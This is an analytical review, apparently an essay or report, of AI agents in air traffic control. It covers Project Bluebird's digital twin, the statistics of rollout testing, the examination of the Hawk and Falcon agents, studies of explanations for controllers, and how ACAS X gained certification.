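The samples differ, so the comparison across columns is rough, but the twin reproduces the overall mix of descents much better than it predicts a given one. Its errors are lower than those of BADA, the industry standard, by 44% for rate of descent and 27% for airspeed. This doesn't show that the twin is accurate enough, since an error of 566 feet a minute, if it persisted, would use up 1,000 feet of separation in under two minutes.

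The one-week test was also probably easier than live use. It started on 1 July 2019, within the July to September training period given by Keane and colleagues, so the model may have learned from some of the same flights. The wind data came from a reanalysis, which is produced afterwards by combining forecasts with observations. A live tool would have only the forecast.

Keane and colleagues set no fixed failure threshold for the population tests. They argue that a sensible threshold would depend on the aircraft type and the number of flights available. For now, they check whether the distributions appear similar and whether each version improves on the last. That is a reasonable way to develop a model, but a certifier would need to know how many conflicts a planner would miss because of errors this large.

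### Calibration and the growth of error

A planner also has to allow for how far wrong a prediction might be. Suppose the twin gives a range of heights that should have a 95% chance of containing aircraft B four minutes from now. If only 80 out of 100 such ranges contain the aircraft, the twin is poorly calibrated. Aircraft end up outside the range four times as often as the planner allows for, and the planner's rollouts will miss some conflicts. Very wide ranges would solve that problem but make the twin useless, because every pair of aircraft would appear to be in conflict.

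Keane and colleagues intend to check calibration separately for climbs, descents and each aircraft type. Otherwise ranges that are too wide in climbs could cancel out ranges that are too narrow in descents. They describe the method but report no results from it. This is a large gap because the case for using many rollouts depends on their spread being right.

The spread should also grow with time, at a rate that depends on whether errors persist. The table shows the distance error caused by a 10-knot error in ground speed. The speed error stays the same in the middle column and changes at random every minute in the last column.

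| Time ahead | Constant error | Typical result if the error changes every minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.2 miles | 0.2 miles |
| 10 minutes | 1.7 miles | 0.5 miles |
| 30 minutes | 5 miles | 0.9 miles |
| 60 minutes | 10 miles | 1.3 miles |

Random errors partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of time. A simulator that treated a persistent error as random would greatly underestimate the uncertainty in its long-range predictions. The twin avoids this mistake in climbs and descents by drawing one set of corrections for each aircraft. This seems right, since an aircraft that is heavy at the start of a climb is still heavy near the top. However, the twin can't yet adjust its predictions to how a particular aircraft is flying. If radar shows a flight climbing unusually slowly, a controller will expect that to continue, while the twin still relies on past flights of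 the same type.

The planned accuracy tests use two time spans: one radar update of 6 seconds, and the interval from one clearance to the next. After each span, the simulated aircraft is reset to its recorded position. A 10-knot speed error puts the aircraft only about 100 feet off after 6 seconds, but Mallard simulates up to an hour ahead. To show that the simulator is accurate enough for plans that long, the researchers would need to report errors at fixed horizons such as 10, 30 and 60 minutes.

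Mallard replans every few seconds from the latest radar positions, so a poor prediction for 50 minutes ahead may do no harm if there is time to correct it. The most important errors are those that remain when the controller has to commit to a clearance.

### What clean rollouts prove

Suppose a planner simulates the same plan many times and never sees a breach of separation. If each rollout has an independent probability *p* of a breach, the chance that all *N* are clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean set, one sets that chance to 5%:

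$$(1-p)^N=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean rollouts, the limit is 3/300, or about 1%. The 95% confidence means that if the true risk were 1%, only about 5 in 100 such sets of rollouts would be clean.

The true risk may be far lower than 1%, but 300 rollouts are too few to show that. A centre that used a thousand such plans a day, each with a 1% risk, would have about ten breaches a day. If the risk were one in ten million, it would have one breach every 27 years.

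If the target were, for illustration, a one in ten million chance of a breach per plan, demonstrating it with rollouts would take about 30 million without a breach, or about 47 million if one contained a breach. The twin usually takes 72 seconds to simulate an hour of traffic, so 30 million hour-long rollouts would take 68 years on one processor, or 25 days on a thousand, but the plan has to be ready within seconds.

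More computing power wouldn't fix the rest of the problem, because the limit applies only to the simulated risk. The twin's developers currently have to set up events such as airspace incursions and radio failures by hand. If an event missing from the rollouts caused a breach in one plan in 100,000, the real risk would be at least a hundred times the target, even after 30 million clean rollouts. The rollouts also have to be independent, because 300 runs that share one wrong wind field are closer to a single test of the wind.

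A planner that searches through many plans is more likely to find an unsafe one that passes the check. A plan with a 1% risk has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-rollout check by luck. If the planner tries 14 such plans, the chance that at least one passes is about even. The search will also favour plans that look safe only because of an error in the simulator. Testing the chosen plan on fresh rollouts would address the luck but not the simulator's errors. Keane and colleagues raise a related question, whether anyone can assure the twin separately from the agents that use it, since the combination may behave in ways that neither does alone.

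Records of real traffic can't settle the matter either. The project has records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, but by the same rule, a type of aircraft behaviour absent from all of them could still occur as often as once in about 6.7 million flights. The model's training data cover only three months of that record, and a distribution fitted to ordinary flights may be badly wrong for extreme ones.

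Developers can instead deliberately create difficult situations. Bluebird uses language models to turn written requests, such as one aircraft following another while a third crosses their path, into traffic scenarios. With automatic feedback on its mistakes, OpenAI's GPT-5 met all the benchmarks for scenarios where no aircraft conflicted. For complex requests, the researchers want controllers to judge the results. Tests like these can reveal a weakness, but not how often it would matter in real traffic.

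One of the twin's safety measures relies less on probability. It uses wide margins for uncertainty and checks whether aircraft would stay apart with no further instruction. A plan that passes depends on a few stated assumptions, such as pilots holding their levels, and a certifier can examine each one. Human examiners apply much the same standard to trainee controllers.

### An examination for software

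Machine Basic Training is Bluebird's adaptation of the five-month course that new NATS trainees take. Carvell and colleagues developed it over a year, holding 15 workshops with controllers and instructors to decide which skills an agent should have to demonstrate. It keeps four of the six competencies assessed in the human course (safety, controlling, planning and coordination) and leaves out communication and human factors.

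Agents can practise on about 30 exercises in Medway, a fictional sector. The examination has three more 30-minute exercises, which the agents don't see beforehand. An instructor watches each run, marks every competency on a four-point scale and writes a report explaining the marks. A certified assessor then reads all the reports and grades each competency satisfactory or unsatisfactory. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but not a pattern of them, and an agent must be satisfactory in every competency to pass.

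Carvell and colleagues tested whether instructors agree with each other by having at least seven of them independently mark each of 19 runs, some performed by human trainees and some by agents. The average Spearman correlation between pairs of markers was 0.59, on a scale from −1 (opposite rankings of the runs) to 1 (identical rankings). Kendall's W, which measures agreement across the whole panel from 0 to 1, was 0.64. These two figures are nearly equivalent, since with seven markers and no ties a W of 0.64 implies an average Spearman correlation of 0.58.

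When the researchers shuffled the marks at random, agreement fell far below these values, so the instructors' agreement was clearly not due to chance. They were also about as consistent on agents as on trainees. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but 0.59 seems closer to moderate. Two competent instructors could still differ on a particular run, which matters because only one instructor marks each run in the examination itself. The written reports and the second judgement by the assessor should help.

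For the exercises, the twin reproduces the training college's own simulator instead of using the learned model described above. In the three examination exercises, the twin's aircraft were on average within 0.3 miles and 40 feet of where the college simulator put them. Instructors had suggested limits of 2.5 miles and 500 feet, beyond which the intended conflicts might change. Between 92% and 100% of aircraft stayed within these limits, depending on the exercise, and the researchers checked the others by hand. This shows that the agents faced the intended problems, but a match between two simulators is not evidence about real aircraft. The college's simulated aircraft also lack the natural variation of real ones.

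### Why Hawk failed on safety

Hawk, the rule-based agent, took the examination in January 2025, and a version revised by its developers took it in August. Falcon, which optimises whole paths, took it only in January.

| Agent and date | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
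| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Falcon did well on coordination because its developers had made the agreed exit conditions a constraint on its plans. In January, three of Hawk's aircraft missed their exit levels. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and Hawk did not have it circle while it changed level. The developers then changed the rules so that Hawk gave exit levels more priority, detected conflicts earlier and positioned aircraft in advance, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level.

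That is real progress, and the developers were evidently able to act on the assessor's comments. However, both rounds seem to have used the same three exercises, and the developers had read the comments on the first attempt, so part of the improvement may be specific to those exercises. Keane and colleagues propose using all 12 versions of the examination that human trainees can receive, which would be a much better test.

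Safety remained unsatisfactory even though Hawk never lost separation. In a comment on Hawk, the assessor noted one unsafe clearance, "with retrospective headings applied", and six failures to ensure separation. Carvell and colleagues don't assign this comment to either round.

An invented case shows what "retrospective" probably means here. Aircraft B is at level 330 and needs to climb to 370, while aircraft A is crossing its path at 350. A careful controller either stops B at 340 until A has passed, or turns the aircraft apart before clearing B to climb through A's level. If an agent instead clears B to 370 and then issues the turns, the aircraft pass safely as long as the turns get through, and the record shows no loss of separation. But if another transmission blocks the radio after the first instruction, B climbs towards A with nothing to keep them apart.

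By examining the agent's method, instructors found seven faults in runs with no losses of separation. An examiner who counted only those losses would have missed the faults, and three exercises are far too few for such a count to mean much. With *N* = 3, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63%, so if the exercises were a random sample of traffic, three runs without a loss would still be compatible with an agent that lost separation in well over half of exercises.

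Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade, and say that current agents are nearing human performance in routine scenarios. "Close to a passing grade" is fair by the number of competencies Hawk passed, but all the taught techniques are meant to serve the one it failed. A pass would also be only an early step, because human trainees then take more advanced courses and must qualify on the particular sector they will control. In the machine version, agents don't talk to pilots or negotiate with neighbouring sectors, and the developers can switch off the simulated wind.

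These results also do not test readable lookahead as Mallard would provide it, because neither agent combines a full plan with named strategies. Carvell and colleagues intend to examine Mallard when it is mature. Mallard's simulated radio failure is aimed at the fault that kept Hawk from passing, so examining Mallard would be more interesting than examining Hawk again.

### Later results and the live trial

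There seems to be no published third round of the examination. The latest findings, from Procter and colleagues in November 2026, come from sessions in which controllers watched Hawk and Falcon and commented aloud. The controllers often judged that the agents fell short of good controlling. In one case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have resumed its own navigation, which the controllers called "over controlling". The sessions produced no grades, so they can't show whether either agent has improved since August 2025.

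Bluebird has also planned a live shadow trial, in which an agent receives real traffic data but sends instructions only to simulated aircraft. Karp and Iannotta reported in *Aerospace America* before Easter 2025 that it would take place in 2026. In an earlier trial with historical traffic, an agent controlled the London Middle sector, from 20,000 to 30,000 feet, while human controllers handled the sector above. The Alan Turing Institute, one of the project's partners, called the results "promising". The twin now has a live data feed, but the project doesn't appear to have published any results from a live trial. Procter and Rouncefield (2026) wrote in *Trust & Air Traffic Control* in November that details of how such agents might be deployed remained unspecified.

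A shadow trial would test the predictor better than it would test the agent. While aircraft in the twin get the same clearances as the real ones, every prediction can be compared with what the real aircraft did, and a few weeks of traffic would be enough to check the calibration of predictions for ordinary descents. Once the agent issues a different clearance, the real aircraft no longer shows what would have happened, so the outcome has to be simulated. The surrounding traffic also still follows the human controllers' decisions, so neighbouring sectors can't react to what the agent does.

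A further step would be a supervised trial in which the agent's advice could affect real traffic. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* suggests making Machine Basic Training a qualification for such a trial. Neither Hawk nor Falcon would qualify on the published grades.

Outsiders can now do some testing with *BluebirdATC*, Project Bluebird's open-source version of the twin, which includes a display and an interface for training agents. The project is using it to host a competition for agent developers. Pepper and colleagues had planned to leave proprietary and licensed components out of the public version. *BluebirdATC* should help researchers compare agents under the same conditions, but they probably can't use it to check the full twin's predictions for London.

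## Do explanations help controllers judge the advice?

Researchers have tested explanations on controllers for several years, but they have rarely checked whether an explanation helps a controller reject bad advice. They have usually asked whether controllers like the explanation, or recorded whether the controllers accept the advice.

If the adviser fails to account for aircraft D, which is already flying at level 340, it might recommend that level for aircraft B. A controller might like the display, understand that the descent keeps B away from A, and accept the advice but still send B into a conflict with D. For safety, the most important outcome is whether the controller notices D and rejects the advice.

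Acceptance can be especially misleading. The invented figures below are for 100 pieces of advice, ten of them unsafe.

| What the controller sees | Sound advice accepted (of 90) | Unsafe advice accepted (of 10) | Overall acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 80 | 5 | 85% |
| Advice with a persuasive explanation | 87 | 9 | 96% |
| Advice with a useful explanation | 82 | 1 | 83% |

An experimenter who measured only acceptance would choose the persuasive explanation and rank the useful one last of the three, even though the persuasive explanation led controllers to issue nine unsafe clearances instead of five.

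### What controllers noticed about Hawk and Falcon

The newest evidence comes from the sessions in which controllers commented aloud as they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. Procter and colleagues put coloured circles round the aircraft that constrained an agent's choice, drew Falcon's planned paths, and listed each agent's recent clearances in a corner of the screen.

The circles helped controllers find mistakes, such as Hawk's needless caution about the 12-knot catch-up described earlier. Controllers could check a circle quickly by comparing the marked aircraft with the radar picture. If the display for B's descent circled A but not D, the controller would also have good reason to doubt that the adviser had taken D into account. But people find it harder to notice something missing than something wrong on the screen.

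In another case, the controllers could see that Hawk should have let an aircraft called AKK8 resume its own navigation, but Hawk was still vectoring it (giving it headings). One controller said, "we don't understand why it's still being vectored". Recognising poor controlling without knowing its cause would be enough to reject one piece of advice, but not to predict when Hawk would do the same again.

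One controller said that Falcon showed its plans for all the other flights, but that "it is a lot to interpret". The difficulty may come partly from Falcon's optimised paths, which look unfamiliar to controllers, as well as from the amount of information. Mallard would be a better test of whether controllers can use a full plan, because it builds its plans from manoeuvres they already know.

Controllers' trust depended on what the agents did. One controller described a growing "negativity" towards an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. This reaction seems healthy, and the display made it possible.

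Procter and colleagues call these findings preliminary and don't report how many controllers took part. They also describe no sessions without the circles, so readers can't tell how many of the errors controllers would have spotted anyway. The controllers were only watching, and someone responsible for the traffic, with pilots calling on the radio, would have less time to study the display.

### One experiment, two opposite conclusions

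*Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports that a visual explanation lowered controllers' workload and made them more willing to use an AI tool. The data come from ARTIMATION, an earlier European project whose own paper reached the opposite conclusion about willingness.

The participants were 11 professionals, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to finish their training at ENAC in Toulouse. A genetic algorithm had found a solution to each conflict by repeatedly recombining and altering candidate solutions and favouring the best. One display, called the "black box", showed only that solution. Another added a heat map of the paths the algorithm had tried, with green where aircraft stayed more than 7 miles apart and red where they came closer.

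*Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) also describes a third display, a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what the controller would have to do after a delay. For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic and studied one display for up to a minute. They then drew the solution they would use themselves and filled in a questionnaire.

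Hurter and colleagues combined two questionnaire items, on whether participants wanted to keep using the tool and whether they liked its display. On this measure, the black box scored significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033) and the storyboard (p < 0.001). Cartocci and colleagues combined the same two items, found a significant difference between the black box and the heat map (p = 0.048), and concluded that participants preferred the heat map.

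The two papers can't both be right if they are based on the same answers. Cartocci and colleagues used a test that shows that two averages differ but not which is higher, and their tables don't give the averages. The interviews strongly support Hurter and colleagues' version. All 11 professionals preferred the black box, and so did six of the ten students when asked about future use, though students praised the heat map's appearance. Cartocci and colleagues also report, in their summary of the interviews, that the experts favoured the black box.

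Most of the controllers chose the "black box" display, but it still gave them a readable plan. It drew each aircraft's current and modified path, marked where to turn and in what order, and gave the smallest distance between the aircraft, which is much of what a lookahead planner would show. The alternative added more information to that plan. Nobody tested a display that gave only an instruction such as "turn left", so the result doesn't show that controllers prefer unexplained advice.

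The extra material doesn't seem to have improved understanding either. Hurter and colleagues asked participants whether they understood why the tool had proposed its solution. For hard conflicts, the average was 3.44 out of 5 with each of the three displays, and for easy ones it was between 4.22 and 4.33. These figures probably cover nine people instead of all 21, because almost all the averages in the paper's table are multiples of one-ninth. In the full sample, though, the black box still did significantly better than the storyboard on a combined measure of understanding.

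ARTIMATION also tried explanations of predicted take-off delays, using SHAP and two similar methods that rank a model's inputs. *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues, 2025) reports that controllers preferred one of the three but criticised them all for not showing why the chosen inputs mattered to operations, so even a mathematically correct ranking can be of no use to a controller.

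### What can brain readings show?

Cartocci and colleagues measured workload with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp. They divided the strength of one rhythm at the front of the head by the strength of another further back, a ratio that tends to rise with mental effort. This ratio was lower with the heat map than with the black box (p = 0.034) for both experts and students.

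The display accounted for about 1.6% of the total variation in the readings. This figure understates the effect because most of the variation came from differences between people, which the experiment could separate out. But the result would not be significant after correcting for the study's four main outcomes, which would lower the p-value threshold to 0.0125. Participants also said in interviews that the heat map cluttered the screen and took longer to analyse.

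Both could be true if participants looked at the heat map less carefully. A lower reading might mean that the explanation made the conflict easier, or that it encouraged people to stop thinking about it. Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, which could help distinguish these possibilities. Participants drew their own solutions, so checking the drawings for conflicts would have been a good start.

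TRUSTY, a European project on remote control towers, also measures brain activity. In March 2025, 17 experienced controllers managed traffic by radio at Toulouse-Blagnac airport while supervising the smaller Muret-Lherm aerodrome remotely. Software analysed video and sound from Muret-Lherm and alerted the controllers to events there. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) says the trial was about trust and how people interact with AI, and "not about measuring controller performance", but gives no results. A project report on stress and mental load followed in June 2025, but access to its files is restricted.

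The tower tool mainly detects things such as a vehicle on a runway, so a controller can check many of its alerts by looking at the picture. It is therefore a poor guide to how well someone could judge a plan for six aircraft. According to CORDIS, the developers eventually want the software to adjust its explanations in response to signs of stress, vigilance and acceptance. This could help a tired controller find the important facts, but adjusting explanations simply to increase acceptance could make bad advice more convincing.

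### Advice in the controller's own style

MAHALO, another European project, compared two ways of making advice easier to work with: explaining it, and making it resemble what the controller would have done. Westin, Borst and colleagues analysed data from 32 controllers, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. The experiment was the largest of those covered here, and the only one that recorded in detail how controllers changed the advice.

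Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they received advice from three sources: a model of their own habits, a model of the group's habits, and an optimiser that used neither. The simplest display showed only the recommended heading. A second added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict, and a third also gave a text explanation that included the target separation. Controllers could accept the advice, turn the aircraft a few degrees more or less, turn it the other way, or change its level. In Sweden, they could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft.

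More explanation had no significant overall effect on any of the measures. If anything, it made responses slightly more negative. Matching the advice to the controller's style had larger but inconsistent effects. In one Swedish scenario, controllers agreed much more with advice in their own style or the group's style than with the optimiser's advice. In one Italian scenario, controllers there preferred the optimiser's advice to advice in their own style.

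The personal models were part of the problem. The researchers had only six examples of how each controller solved a given conflict, and most controllers didn't solve it the same way every time. That was too little data to train a neural network for each controller, so the researchers built the personal models from whatever patterns they could find.

With the fullest explanation in one Italian scenario, controllers who normally left about as much separation as the optimiser typically kept its target unchanged, while those with different habits typically changed it by about 2.6 miles. The explanation made it easier for controllers to see that the software's margin differed from their own, so they adjusted the advice.

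On this reading, the explanation worked even though acceptance fell. But the optimiser aimed for at least 6.6 miles in every scenario, so these controllers were correcting a matter of style rather than a dangerous error. Understanding also had little room to improve, because with two aircraft at the same level, many controllers rated theirs at 5 or 6 out of 6 when they saw only a heading. Explanations might help more in conflicts like the one with A, B and C, where a third aircraft rules out the usual solution.

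*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) turns these results into design guidelines and concludes that transparency isn't required as long as the system is doing the right thing. That may be true of whether controllers accept the advice, but it is little help to someone who has to judge whether the advice is right.

### Has anyone tested wrong advice?

TAPAS, a Spanish-led European project, came closest to answering this question. Valle and colleagues tested their conflict tool over three days with controllers from ENAIRE, Spain's air traffic control company, using recorded traffic above flight level 345 near Madrid. In some runs, the software resolved conflicts itself while the controller monitored it, and the researchers made it malfunction. The controllers noticed every time and resolved the remaining conflicts by hand.

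Valle and colleagues say they expected this result from well-trained controllers. They don't report the number of runs or describe the malfunctions. If there were five runs, missing none would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 45%. They didn't compare controllers with and without explanations, so the result can't show that the display helped. A tool that stops resolving conflicts is also easier to catch than one that recommends level 340 without accounting for D.

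| Study | Liking | Acceptance | Understanding | Rejecting wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procter and colleagues | Comments | Not measured | Comments | Controllers spotted errors but had nothing to accept or reject |
| Hurter and colleagues | Ratings | Agreement, yes or no | Ratings | Not measured |
| Cartocci and colleagues | Ratings and EEG | Agreement ratings | Ratings | Not measured |
| Westin and colleagues | Agreement ratings | Every response recorded | Ratings | No unsafe advice in the design |
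| Valle and colleagues | Questionnaires and interviews | Observed | Questionnaires and interviews | Malfunctions only, with no comparison |

ENAC's account of TRUSTY doesn't give enough detail for a row in the table. In Hah and colleagues' earlier trial, controllers did ignore advice that put aircraft at the wrong flight level for their direction of travel, but that advice created no conflicts and the error was visible at a glance.

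A proper test would give controllers the same traffic with and without the explanation, and make a small share of the advice unsafe. The explanation should reveal some of the errors, such as a missing aircraft, but not others, such as a wrong wind forecast. The researchers would then count the unsafe advice that controllers accepted and the sound advice that they rejected. To show that controllers catch at least 95% of unsafe advice, the researchers would need about 60 unsafe cases with no misses. Even then, the test might overstate how much unsafe advice controllers catch at work, since someone who meets bad advice several times an hour will be more alert than someone who meets it once a year.

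### Over-reliance and time pressure

In the TAPAS trials, the Spanish controllers tended to accept a clearance they disagreed with if it solved the conflict. This isn't necessarily over-reliance, since a controller who takes over a sector from a colleague also works with solutions they wouldn't have chosen. But a controller who might be liable for overriding the tool has another reason to accept its advice.

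Experience seems to affect how controllers weigh the software's advice. In ARTIMATION's interviews, professionals tended to treat their own solution as the standard the software's had to improve on, while students gave both equal weight. Students were also more likely to doubt their own solution when the software proposed a different one. Their greater trust may be a concern, because they have the least experience to draw on when judging the advice.

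Several controllers told Hurter and colleagues that they would be more willing to accept advice when traffic was complex or their workload was high. Advice could help most in those situations, but they would also have the least time to check it. They thought the heat map and storyboard were less suitable then, because studying them takes time and could draw attention away from the rest of the sector. The heat map could also hide information on the radar display.

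None of the experiments reproduced this pressure very well. In ARTIMATION, participants had to look at each display for at least 30 seconds, as long as an entire decision initially takes in Pérez-Castán and colleagues' execution mode. They dealt with one conflict at a time and had no pilots to talk to. MAHALO's controllers sent instructions by data link instead of radio, and the software handled routine tasks. The amount of explanation had no measurable effect on their workload ratings, but this doesn't show that they could absorb the explanations in a busy sector. The TAPAS trials were more realistic, with someone playing the pilots on the radio and no planning colleague to share the work. Controllers in those trials said they often lacked time for more information than the tool already gave them.

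The experiments were also too short to show what happens once people get used to a tool. ARTIMATION's sessions lasted up to two hours and MAHALO's about three. Controllers in ARTIMATION and TAPAS worried that they would lose skills, and some in ARTIMATION expected that people who trusted the tool would stop checking it. That seems plausible, but finding out would take months of observation. Developers could start by recording how long controllers look at the relevant traffic before accepting the tool's advice, and whether that time shrinks.

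### What to show live and what to keep for later

For live use, the evidence supports a small display of the plan and its consequences. The Spanish controllers wanted to see one solution by default and search for others only if they chose to. They valued seeing a solution's effect before deciding more than an explanation of how the software had reached it. This is probably the best support from controllers for showing them a simulated plan, though it comes from interviews with an unstated number of people. Flow managers in the same project had similar views. They already trust a EUROCONTROL program that assigns delays to flights because it solves the problem, even though they can't see how it works.

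For aircraft B, the live display should show the descent, the later climb, the smallest predicted separation, and the aircraft that make the descent necessary. Cocchioni and colleagues suggest that the separation alone would be enough in urgent cases, but that seems too little. If the adviser has missed D, a figure of "8 miles" may be correct for every aircraft it included and still falsely reassure the controller. Marking the included aircraft takes little space and gives the controller a chance to notice that one is missing.

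The rest could wait until the controller asks. Fennedy and colleagues interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries about an imaginary conflict adviser and found that they were less likely to want an explanation when the advice matched their own view. Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend concentrating explanations on disagreements. But a controller and an adviser can agree because both have overlooked D, so the basic traffic facts should appear every time and only the reasoning behind the choice should depend on a request.

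The timing of advice could matter as well. Cocchioni and colleagues recommend giving it before the controller has decided what to do. This should save time and avoid disagreements with the software, but the controller then has no solution of their own to compare with the advice. In training, at least, instructors could sometimes delay the advice until the trainee has chosen a solution.

Training and review are better suited to detailed explanations. All eight controllers in Fennedy and colleagues' interviews wanted an explanation when they had to write a report, and seven wanted one when they had to justify a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the software, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Controllers can do most of this away from the radar screen. For example, a controller could use Mallard's conflict history after the shift to find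 out why the planner had rejected the lane change.

Keane and colleagues likewise think it is impractical to show an assessor every branch of an agent's decision tree in real time. They suggest turning the agent's plans into flight strips, the compact records that controllers already use to track each flight. They also expect human assessors to establish whether an agent's explanations are valid. Assessors can judge whether a plan is sensible, but they can't tell by watching whether the stated reason caused it. To test that, engineers would still have to rerun cases with altered traffic.

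Two ARTIMATION participants warned against using AI tools too early in training, because students might copy the software before developing their own strategies. Once students can control traffic without help, their exercises should include plausible but wrong advice, such as a descent into D's level with a clear and convincing explanation.

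## Does certification need readable lookahead?

No regulator seems to require an AI adviser to simulate the traffic ahead or show its plan. The European, American, British and international documents described earlier call for evidence, testing, safety assessments and sometimes explanations, and mostly leave the method to the developer. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or processes for meeting them. That could change, because EASA's AI specifications are still a proposal and it has yet to publish its rules for particular parts of aviation.

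The recommendation comes from Kent and colleagues, researchers who argue that an air traffic agent must both verify safety under uncertainty and be interpretable, and that existing agents tend to sacrifice one for the other.

### The argument for lookahead

Applied to certification, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A plan makes predictions, which people can check against what happens.
2. Engineers can trace each step of the plan to a rule or requirement.
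3. Controllers and instructors can judge the plan by standards they already use.
4. After a failure, investigators can tell whether the fault was in the simulator, the strategy or the data.
5. A certifier should therefore require a readable plan.

The claim about predictions has the best support, because Project Bluebird's researchers have compared their digital twin with recorded flights. But these comparisons only test the simulator, and a planner can choose badly even when its predictions are accurate.

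Traceability depends more on rules than on lookahead. Engineers can trace Hawk's clearances to rules even though it has no full plan. Falcon has full plans, but engineers can't trace the turns in them to rules.

Instructors have graded both of those agents on their actions, using the standards they apply to trainees. Hawk had no long-range plan for them to inspect, so experts can evidently judge an agent without one.

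The claim about locating failures is plausible, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. Researchers could hide faults in a planner's wind data, aircraft model and strategies, then measure whether investigators find them faster with a lookahead log than with a black-box log.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that lookahead is useful. To conclude that certifiers should require it, one also has to assume that no other evidence would be good enough. Aviation authorities have already approved a system that casts doubt on this assumption.

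### How ACAS X chooses an advisory

ACAS X is a family of onboard collision avoidance systems for aircraft. It is a last resort for when flight planning and air traffic control have failed to keep aircraft apart, and it is most active in the final minute before a possible collision. The version for airliners gives pilots instructions such as to climb, descend or level off.

Its predecessor, TCAS, is closer to readable lookahead. TCAS projects both aircraft forward in straight lines (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). If they would pass too close, it simulates a standard climb and a standard descent, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then chooses the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation.

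Those steps are easy to follow, but TCAS also has many special rules, and changing one can affect collision risk and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. TCAS plans for a single assumed future, so it can perform badly when pilots don't act as assumed.

ACAS X uses a large table of numbers instead. To build it, the designers divide possible encounters into a finite set of states. In the vertical version, a state consists of the difference in height, each aircraft's vertical speed, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation. The designers assign a very large penalty to a collision and smaller penalties to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory.

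Software then fills in the table by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the moment of collision. In simplified form, the expected cost of action *a* in state *s* is

$$Q(s,a)=c(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\min_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where *c* is the immediate cost and *P* is the probability that state *s′* comes next. The minimum is the cost of the best action from that next state. The probabilities allow for random accelerations by the other aircraft and for slow responses by pilots.

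As an invented example, suppose a collision has a cost of 10,000 and an alert has a cost of 100. In one state, the chance of a collision is 5% if the pilot does nothing and 1% if the pilot climbs. The table then contains 500 for doing nothing and 200 for climbing (100 for the alert plus 100 for the remaining risk), so ACAS X advises a climb. If both risks were ten times smaller, the costs would be 50 and 110, and ACAS X would issue no alert. The costs can therefore determine when the system alerts without anyone writing a rule for it.

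In flight, the sensors can't determine the exact state, so the software averages the table's values over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probability, and picks the best action. Designers also add a few readable adjustments, such as one that discourages descents close to the ground.

### How ACAS X gained approval

The developers tested ACAS X in simulation because they couldn't validate it by reading through the table. They built statistical models of aircraft encounters from nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States, then simulated large numbers of encounters. They counted unnecessary alerts and near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Testing and adjusting the logic took 15 months.

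Because near-collisions are rare, the developers also searched for them. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes using reinforcement learning to find the most likely ways for the system to fail, which helped to certify the system and improve its design.

Flight tests followed, including 279 scripted encounters for the airliner version and a nine-month evaluation in ordinary operations. The evaluation led to further changes to the traffic alerts and the tracking software.

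RTCA, an American aviation standards body, accepted the ACAS X standard, which includes the logic as computer code, in September 2018. RTCA and EUROCAE develop such standards with regulators, manufacturers, pilots and controllers. Authorities then approve each manufacturer's equipment and its installation on particular aircraft. The approval process also covers training and procedures. In service, aircraft broadcast every advisory that tells a pilot to manoeuvre, so analysts can look for problems.

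### What the approval shows about legibility

Based on testing, regulators replaced readable rules with an optimised table, which gives the pilot an advisory but no plan or list of rejected alternatives. Regulators can therefore approve an aviation safety system without a readable plan for every decision.

However, the table is easier to inspect than a neural network. Engineers can plot slices of it and work out the reasons for results that could look like faults. For example, the table sometimes gives no recommendation just before a collision, because neither a climb nor a descent would help. It may also give none when the other aircraft is at nearly the same height but still some way off, because it can be better to wait until it is clear which aircraft will be higher.

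ACAS X also depends on lookahead, although nobody sees it. The backward calculation accounts for possible futures before the table goes on board. So the approval of ACAS X doesn't show that regulators would accept a system with no explicit model of what happens next.

The pilot's job also differs from the controller's. Pilots have seconds to act, and procedures give the advisory priority over a controller's instructions. A controller using a conflict adviser usually has minutes, and the provider may be relying on the controller to reject bad advice. Displaying the plan could help the controller do that, so the case for displaying it is stronger than in the cockpit.

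Size is another obstacle. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) counts 16 advisories plus "clear of conflict", and each table considers one pair of aircraft. A table describing 15 aircraft with four numbers each, and ten possible values per number, would have 10⁶⁰ states. ACAS X combines the costs for each pair when there are several intruders, but the example with aircraft C shows that a sector plan needs more than that.

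### Proving that a network has a property

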